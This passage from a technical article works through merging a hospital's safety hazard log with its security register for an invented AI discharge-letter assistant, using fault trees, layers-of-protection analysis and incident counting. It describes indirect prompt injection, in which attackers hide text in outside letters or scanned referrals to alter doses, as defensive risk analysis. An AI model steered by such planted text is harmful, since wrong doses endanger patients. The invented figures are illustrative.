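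No published measurement seems to show that either arrangement reduces duplicates. Dstl's trial had no comparison group, and nobody counted duplicate risks. Johnson's partial evaluation covered relationships and gaps. *Secure by design through integrated security, safety and human factors* (2026), a paper on a similar trial, reports that combining the analyses early helps to identify risks that cross between disciplines. That may well be true, but finding more of these risks does not mean recording each one only once, and it could lengthen both logs. The rail and IET codes are based on expert judgement.

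It would not be difficult to test the two arrangements. Several pairs of safety and security teams could analyse the same product, with half the pairs using one log and half using two linked logs. An independent reviewer would then count the records that repeat another record's defect, initiator and harm. The reviewer would also need to count distinct risks that the teams had merged by mistake, since an administrator could eliminate duplicates by closing every similar-looking entry, including those for distinct risks.

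## A worked example: merging two logs for a hospital letter assistant

Whether a hospital keeps one log or two, someone has to compare the records and decide which to close. This section works through that task for an assistant that drafts discharge letters. The hospital, its records and its figures are invented, but the product is realistic. *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries* describes how researchers used GPT-4 to draft parts of discharge summaries from patient records at Imperial College Healthcare NHS Trust in London.

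The invented hospital sends 100,000 discharge letters a year. The assistant reads each patient's notes, including letters from other organisations, and drafts a letter to the patient and the family doctor that lists the medicines the patient should take and their doses. A clinician reviews every draft before signing it. The safety team has four rows about the assistant in its hazard log (H-1 to H-4), and the security team has four in its register (S-1 to S-4).

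| Record | Title | Wrong-dose letters reaching patients each year | Safeguard, as written |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H-1 | Assistant invents a dose | 2 | Clinician check |
| H-2 | Letter leaves out a medicine | Not yet estimated | Clinician check |
| H-3 | Assistant is down and patients leave without letters | None | Staff write letters by hand |
| H-4 | Clinician signs a letter without reading it | No separate figure | Spot checks |
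| S-1 | Misinformation: false doses | 2 | Human in the loop |
| S-2 | Indirect prompt injection through outside letters | 1.5 | Human in the loop |
| S-3 | Unbounded consumption: attacker floods the assistant with requests | None | Limit on requests |
| S-4 | Misinformation: thief uses a stolen login to write false letters | None | Login checks |

The model invents a dose in 20 drafts a year and reviewers miss 10% of them, so 2 reach patients. Both teams recorded these 2 letters. Attackers' hidden text changes the dose in another 5 drafts a year. Reviewers miss 30% of these because the attackers choose plausible doses, so 1.5 reach patients. A manager who adds up the column gets 5.5, which counts the first 2 letters twice. The figures are for letters rather than injuries, since a pharmacist may notice the dose or the patient may come to no harm.

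### Rewriting the rows

Joining the rows that end in the same result would combine the lists quickly, but it resembles a shortcut that NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) warns engineers against. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from one unwanted event and works down to everything that could cause it. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from each faulty part and works up to its consequences. The same consequences appear in both, but NASA calls it bad practice to build a fault tree by joining several FMEAs, because the causes in an FMEA are not chosen to fit together and some may repeat or contain others.

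The hospital's two lists have the same weakness. NASA says an FMEA can still help engineers check a fault tree, and the hospital can use its lists in the same way. The team starts from the harm, works down to the causes, and then checks that every row from the old lists has a place. To do this, it rewrites each row under five headings.

| Record | Harm | Hazardous state | Cause | Initiator | Safeguard |
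| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| H-1 | Patient takes a wrong dose | Letter states a dose nobody prescribed | No comparison of drafts with the prescription record | Model invents a dose | Clinician's review |
| S-1 | As H-1 | As H-1 | As H-1 | As H-1 | As H-1 |
| S-2 | Patient takes a wrong dose | Letter states a dose nobody prescribed | No comparison with the prescription record; outside text can also steer the model | Attacker hides text in an outside letter | Clinician's review |
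| H-2 | Patient stops a medicine they need | Letter omits a prescribed medicine | No comparison with the prescription record | Model leaves out a medicine | Clinician's review |
| H-3 | Delayed treatment | Patient goes home without a letter | No spare capacity | Any outage | Letters written by hand |
| S-3 | Delayed treatment | Patient goes home without a letter | No spare capacity | Attacker floods the assistant | Limit on requests |
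| S-4 | Someone obtains medicines by fraud | False letter in the hospital's name | Login needs only a password | Thief uses a stolen login | Login checks |
| H-4 | None of its own | None of its own | None of its own | None of its own | Describes the review failing |

The rewriting also shows that "clinician check" and "human in the loop" both refer to the same person reading the same draft on the same screen, so the team gives this safeguard a single identifier, C-1.

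NASA advises engineers to agree on a naming scheme before they build a fault tree, and to have a procedure that makes it unlikely for one event to get two names. Its example identifiers combine a component's type, number and failure mode, so MOV-1233-FTO means motor-operated valve 1233 fails to open. Renaming events in a finished tree is difficult and likely to cause mistakes. Two teams that have kept separate lists for years must rename events late, which is a good reason to have a second person check the rewritten table against the originals.

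### Judging the pairs

Eight rows make 28 possible pairs, which two people can read in an afternoon. With 200 rows in each log, there would be 40,000 pairs between the logs alone, so a team would sort the rows by hazardous state and compare only those that share one. Sorting by title would have paired S-1 with S-4, because both titles begin with "misinformation", and missed the match between S-1 and H-1.

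The team then gives each candidate pair one of the four relations set out at the start.

| Pair | Relation | Action |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H-1 and S-1 | The same record twice | Close one |
| H-1 and S-2 | Shared cause, different initiators | Keep both figures, link to one cause |
| H-3 and S-3 | S-3 is one cause of H-3 | Keep both open, count outages once |
| H-1 and H-4 | H-4 is part of how H-1 reaches a patient | Move H-4 to the record for C-1 |
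| S-1 and S-4 | Same word, different things | No link |

To show that H-1 and S-1 are duplicates, the team has to check where each figure of 2 came from as well as whether the descriptions match. Here the safety team took the figure from a pharmacy audit, and the security team copied it from the safety team's report. If the security team had found two other letters in an audit of its own, the rows would still describe one risk, but the estimate would have to rise. The team can compare the letters' reference numbers to see whether both figures count the same letters.

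H-4 is overreliance, which OWASP listed as a separate risk in 2023. Suppose clinicians sign 4% of drafts unread. Those drafts would contain 0.8 of the 20 invented doses and 0.2 of the 5 planted ones, so about one wrong dose a year would reach a patient because nobody read the letter. That dose is already in the figures, because unread drafts are among the 10% and the 30% that reviewers miss. Rating H-4 at 1 a year and adding it would count the dose twice. When one human error of this kind can cause failures in several places, NASA's rule is that engineers show it in each place under the same identifier.

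H-2 has no matching entry in the other log. Someone might still close it along with S-1, because OWASP's 2026 definition of misinformation includes incomplete information. H-2 shares a cause with H-1, and one automatic comparison with the prescription record could fix both. But a missing medicine is a different error from a false dose, and reviewers may overlook it more often, so H-2 stays open with a link to the shared cause.

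### Choosing a master record and closing the duplicate

The team makes H-1 the master record because it already has a clinical severity rating and a link to the overdose in the log's list of accidents. S-1 could have been the master record if the security team were able to judge how badly a wrong dose would hurt someone.

H-1's title has to change, because "Assistant invents a dose" would exclude the attack. NASA tells engineers to describe a fault precisely, including the conditions under which it occurs, and to make the box bigger if the words do not fit. Engineers may abbreviate words but should "resist the temptation to abbreviate ideas". H-1 becomes "Discharge letter states a dose that nobody prescribed". Beneath it, H-1a covers doses that the model invents, and H-1b covers doses that an attacker's text changes.

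The team closes S-1 instead of deleting it, as the defence procedure requires for any hazard, and adds a note: "Duplicate of H-1a. Same cause, initiator and harm; both figures come from the pharmacy audit." The team moves S-1's open actions, owner's name and OWASP label (LLM07:2026) to H-1a. S-2 stays open in the security register because the security team still has to stop outside text from steering the model. It no longer has its own patient figure and refers to H-1b instead.

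### Recomputing the total

The team can now draw the merged record as a small fault tree. The event at the top is a letter with a wrong dose reaching a patient. Below it is an OR gate, so any one branch is enough to cause it. Each branch ends in an AND gate, so the draft must contain a wrong dose and the reviewer must miss it. If the events are rare, the team can add the frequencies of the branches at the OR gate. At each AND gate, it multiplies the number of bad drafts by the chance that the reviewer misses one.

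Total = (20 × 0.10) + (5 × 0.30) = 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 letters a year

Adding the branches slightly overstates the total if one letter can contain both an invented dose and a planted one. If the two were unrelated, this would happen to 20 × 5 ÷ 100,000 = 0.001 drafts a year, or one draft every thousand years. NASA considers the difference between counting and excluding such overlaps too small to matter in most fault trees.

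The same tree shows what went wrong with 5.5. NASA warns that if one event appears under an OR gate with two names, the calculation counts it twice. According to PTC's *MOCUS*, a manual page for fault tree software, the program replaces each gate with its inputs until it has lists of basic events, called cut sets, each of which is enough to cause the event at the top. It then removes any cut set that contains a shorter one. An event that appears in several parts of the tree, called a repeated event, happens in all of them at once. The program would find three cut sets if H-1 and S-1 had separate names, and two if they shared one. It can't detect that "invented dose" and "misinformation" are the same event, so a person has to settle that before the calculation starts.

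The opposite mistake is to count the attack in the error row. Someone might reason that a wrong dose is the same hazard whatever its cause, put all 25 drafts in H-1a and apply its 10% miss rate. That gives 2.5 letters a year, one less than the correct total.

A single row could give the right answer with an average miss rate of 14% (3.5 divided by 25), but only while a fifth of the wrong doses come from attackers. If attacks rose from 5 drafts to 20, the single row would predict 40 × 0.14 = 5.6 letters, while the separate rows would give 2 + 6 = 8. NASA's instruction for AND gates avoids this error. When one event affects the chances of another, engineers should define the second as "B given the occurrence of A". Here that means using one miss rate for doses that the model invented and another for doses that an attacker chose to look plausible.

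In *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026) assessed the security of a healthcare assistant with trees of attacks and defences. They rate how easy each step is but apply the impact only once, at the attacker's final goal, because rating it at every step would double count the consequences along a path.

These scores would not give the hospital its total, however. When an attacker has several routes to a goal, Nagaraja and Bahsi use the score of the easiest one. This makes sense for an attacker who needs only one route, but the hospital receives wrong letters from both branches, so taking only the larger branch would give 2 and leave out the attack. Nagaraja and Bahsi also treat human review as a requirement for user interaction. This lowers the score by a fixed amount however carefully the person reads, so a security score cannot replace the 30%.

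### One review with two names

Merging can also introduce an error that neither log had. When the team moves S-1's contents to H-1a, it also moves the safeguard, so the master record lists both "clinician check" and "human in the loop". These are the same check, but an assessor who treats them as two barriers, each missing 10%, will calculate 20 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.2 letters a year instead of 2. The same mistake with the planted doses gives 5 × 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.45 instead of 1.5. The total falls to 0.65, less than a fifth of the true figure, even though the hospital's checks have not changed.

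In a fault tree, this is the same naming mistake under an AND gate. According to NASA, giving one failure two names would make the calculation wrongly treat it as a double failure. The mistake therefore makes the risk look too high under an OR gate and too low under an AND gate. Using C-1 wherever the review appears prevents the underestimate.

The table below compares the treatments. Suppose the hospital has decided to suspend the assistant if more than 3 wrong-dose letters a year reach patients.

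| Treatment | Calculation | Letters a year | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain addition | 2 + 2 + 1.5 | 5.5 | Suspend |
| Duplicate closed, attack kept separate | 2 + 1.5 | 3.5 | Suspend |
| Attack folded into the error row | 25 × 0.10 | 2.5 | Continue |
| Review credited twice | 0.2 + 0.45 | 0.65 | Continue |

Plain addition happens to give the right decision here, but it could still waste money. If another hazard of equal severity affected 4 patients a year, the total of 5.5 would lead the hospital to repair the letters first, when it should deal with the other hazard first. The two low totals are worse, because they lead the hospital to keep an unacceptable system running.

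Chemical plants have a rule against crediting one safeguard twice. Their engineers use layers of protection analysis (LOPA), which multiplies the frequency of an initiating event by the probability that each safeguard fails. This is valid only if the safeguards are independent. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' glossary entry *Independent protection layer (IPL)* defines an independent layer as one that can stop the accident without being affected by the initiating event or by any other layer. Jin explains in *Dependent, Independent and Pseudo-Independent Protection Layers in Risk Analysis* that the usual practice is to give no credit to a layer that fails this test, although many real plants have layers that partly depend on each other.

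Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a consultancy's technical note, applies the rule to people. If two safeguards can fail from the same cause, the analyst should credit only one, and the cautious choice is the one more likely to fail. An operator whose mistake starts the sequence cannot also be the safeguard against it. The letter assistant has a similar problem when a doctor writes an ambiguous note, the model misreads it, and the same doctor reviews the letter. The doctor knows what the note was meant to say and may read the intended dose into the letter, so ten per cent is probably too generous for those letters.

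Professionals often break these rules. In *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*, Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) examined 15 studies, most of them done by consultants, that British fuel depot operators had submitted to the safety regulator after the Buncefield explosion. Many did not show that their protection layers were independent, and the same level gauge or controller often seemed to serve more than one layer. Some analysts counted low staffing more than once, as a reason few people would be in the danger area and again in the chance that someone would die.

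One company listed the failure of its automatic tank gauge as an initiating event, then took credit for the gauge's alarm, with a 0.3 chance of failure, as protection against a tank overflowing. This cut the estimated frequency of overflows that began with a broken gauge by 70%, even though the alarm depended on that same gauge. Chambers and colleagues had only the documents that the companies supplied, so some of their criticisms may be unfair to a particular site. Still, a hospital whose staff have much less practice with these calculations could make the same kind of mistake.

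### Adding a real second check

Suppose the hospital decides to achieve the reduction from 2 to 0.2 by having a pharmacist read each letter after the clinician. British guidance on fuel depots, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, grades such checks by how much the checker depends on the first person. Dependence is complete if there is no reason for the checker to notice what the first person missed. It is low if the checker is sufficiently independent and the check is designed to bring out errors. If the analyst cannot justify a grade, the guidance allows no reduction in risk for the check.

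A pharmacist who compares the letter with the prescription record would probably catch both kinds of error, because the record is a separate source of information. Checking only that the finished letter looks sensible adds little, especially if an attacker has planted a plausible dose. The guidance also says that people may take less care when they know somebody will check their work, so the clinician's 10% could rise after the pharmacist starts.

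NASA gives an example of how much a small dependence can matter. Three components each fail with a probability of one in a thousand. If the failures are independent, all three fail together about once in a billion. If 1% of failures have a cause that affects all three, the probability becomes one in a hundred thousand, ten thousand times higher.

The effect on two human checks is smaller but still large. If the pharmacist also missed 10% of invented doses, independently of the clinician, 0.2 letters a year would get through. But if the same thing, such as a wrong dose in an old note that both consult, also misled the pharmacist in a fifth of the clinician's misses, those cases alone would let through 20 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.4 letters a year, twice the figure that assumes independence. Chambers (2016), in slides on the limits of LOPA, says it is problematic to demonstrate that operators and their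 tasks are independent. A program that compares each dose with the prescription record would be easier to defend as a second barrier.

### How good the review figures are

The totals depend heavily on the miss rates, and research on clinical notes offers only a rough guide. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in dentistry and wider healthcare reports that human checking reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. About one in eight remained, close to the invented 10%. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports an audit of 50 drafts that found one fabrication, a record of procedures that nobody had performed. Of the six physicians who worked from that draft, five removed the false text and the least experienced left it in. One fabrication is too few to fix a rate, but the result suggests that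 a hospital should not assume the same miss rate for all its staff.

The same audit found six omissions. Of 36 notes that physicians wrote by hand for those cases, 21 lacked the same item, so many of the omissions may not have mattered. *For the record* warns that omissions are particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice what is absent. The hospital therefore cannot use H-1a's 10% for H-2.

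Rare errors are also hard to watch for. With 25 wrong doses in 100,000 drafts, a clinician who signs 1,000 letters a year would see one about every four years. The other letters give little reason for suspicion. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, clinicians at a Dutch hospital judged 292 pairs of summaries blind and scored the AI and physician versions about equally for correctness. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* notes that a model's writing is fluent whether or not it is correct. *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions* warns that fatigue from reviewing many notes could lead staff to overlook errors. A miss rate measured in the first month of use may therefore understate the rate a year later.

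However, clinicians do look at doses. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that they frequently revise details that can change clinical meaning, including names and medication dosages. We can't tell from edits alone how many wrong doses they left uncorrected.

The hospital can measure its own miss rate by planting known errors in test drafts. If reviewers see 200 drafts with an invented dose, mixed in with many correct drafts, a true miss rate of 10% would produce about 20 misses, enough for a usable estimate. A second set, in which a pharmacist has made the invented doses as plausible as possible, would test the 30% figure.

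Measuring how often drafts contain a wrong dose is harder. At a rate of 20 in 100,000, the staff would have to read 5,000 letters to expect a single invented dose. Automatically comparing every draft with the prescription record would find every wrong dose much faster, but this comparison is the missing safeguard. A hospital that builds it to measure the problem might as well use it to stop those letters.

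### Counting incidents

Besides estimates, the two logs contain records of past incidents. Last year the safety team recorded 14 incidents in which somebody found a wrong dose in a draft or a letter, and the security team recorded 9. By matching letter numbers and dates, the team finds that six incidents appear in both logs, so the total is 14 + 9 − 6 = 17, not 23.

Keeping only the longer list would have lost three incidents that the safety team never heard about. Those three may matter more than the others. If the security team found them because it was looking for hidden text, they are the hospital's best evidence for the figure of 5 in H-1b.

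The overlap also gives a rough idea of how many incidents nobody recorded. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. If the two teams found incidents independently, the same method gives 14 × 9 ÷ 6 = 21 incidents in all, so both teams missed about four. But the teams were probably not independent, because obvious errors are more likely to reach both lists. This enlarges the overlap, so 21 is probably too low. A team that had deleted its duplicates could not make even this weak estimate, because it requires knowing which six incidents the lists share.

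The 17 and the 3.5 should not go into the same total, because most of the 17 are drafts that a reviewer corrected, while the 3.5 are letters that reach patients.

### Reopening the merge

A merge is a judgement about the system at one moment. The defence procedure lists when a team should update its hazard log, and the same events are good reasons to look again at a merge. MOD includes new hazards that come from a change in the design, a procedure or the operating environment, as well as relevant incidents and new information about existing hazards. For the letter assistant, the following would justify another look at H-1:

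- The supplier replaces the model, which could change how often it invents doses and how easily outside text steers it.
- The hospital stops reviewing routine letters, or starts sending doses straight to pharmacy software without a person reading them.
- Somebody repairs the defect for one initiator only, for example with a filter for hidden instructions, which leaves invented doses untouched.
- An investigation changes the cause of an incident.

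The last of these can change the total even when the number of wrong drafts stays the same. Suppose an investigator finds that one of the 20 invented doses came from white text in a scanned referral letter. H-1a falls to 19 drafts and 1.9 letters, and H-1b rises to 6 drafts and 1.8 letters. The total goes from 3.5 to 3.7 letters because reviewers miss a larger share of planted doses.

None of this would normally be a reason to reopen S-1, since the invented doses remain one risk. The team should reopen S-1 if its cause, initiator or harm no longer matches H-1a, as could happen if the security team began using S-1 for false allergies as well as doses. The reopened record should keep its old number so that earlier references still work.

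### What an auditor should be able to trace

MOD requires a hazard log to record what decisions the team made, when and why. Its suggested layout includes a journal with the date of the log's first entry, later entries with their reference numbers, and references to committee minutes. An auditor of the merge should be able to start from S-1 and find its original wording, the pointer to H-1a, the relation the team chose, the reason, the date and the names of the people who agreed. The auditor should also be able to trace the 3.5 back to the 20 and 5 drafts, the two miss rates and the source of each number. The merge is not finished until someone can repeat the arithmetic from the records alone.

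Safeguards should be traceable too, so every row that relies on the clinician's review should refer to C-1, and C-1 should have one miss rate for each kind of error, with the date of the last test. Primatech says that a layer qualifies only if its design allows periodic checks that it still works. A review recorded only by a signature would be hard to check, because the signature is the same whether or not the clinician read the letter. The time each draft was open on the screen would be better evidence, though a letter can stay open while the clinician is talking to a patient.

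The auditor should also check how the hospital reports the change. Each hazard log report describes the log on a given date, so a report from before the merge would give 5.5 and one from after it would give 3.5. A committee comparing them could conclude that the assistant had become 36% safer. The journal should label the change as a correction, and the next report should restate the earlier figure as 3.5.
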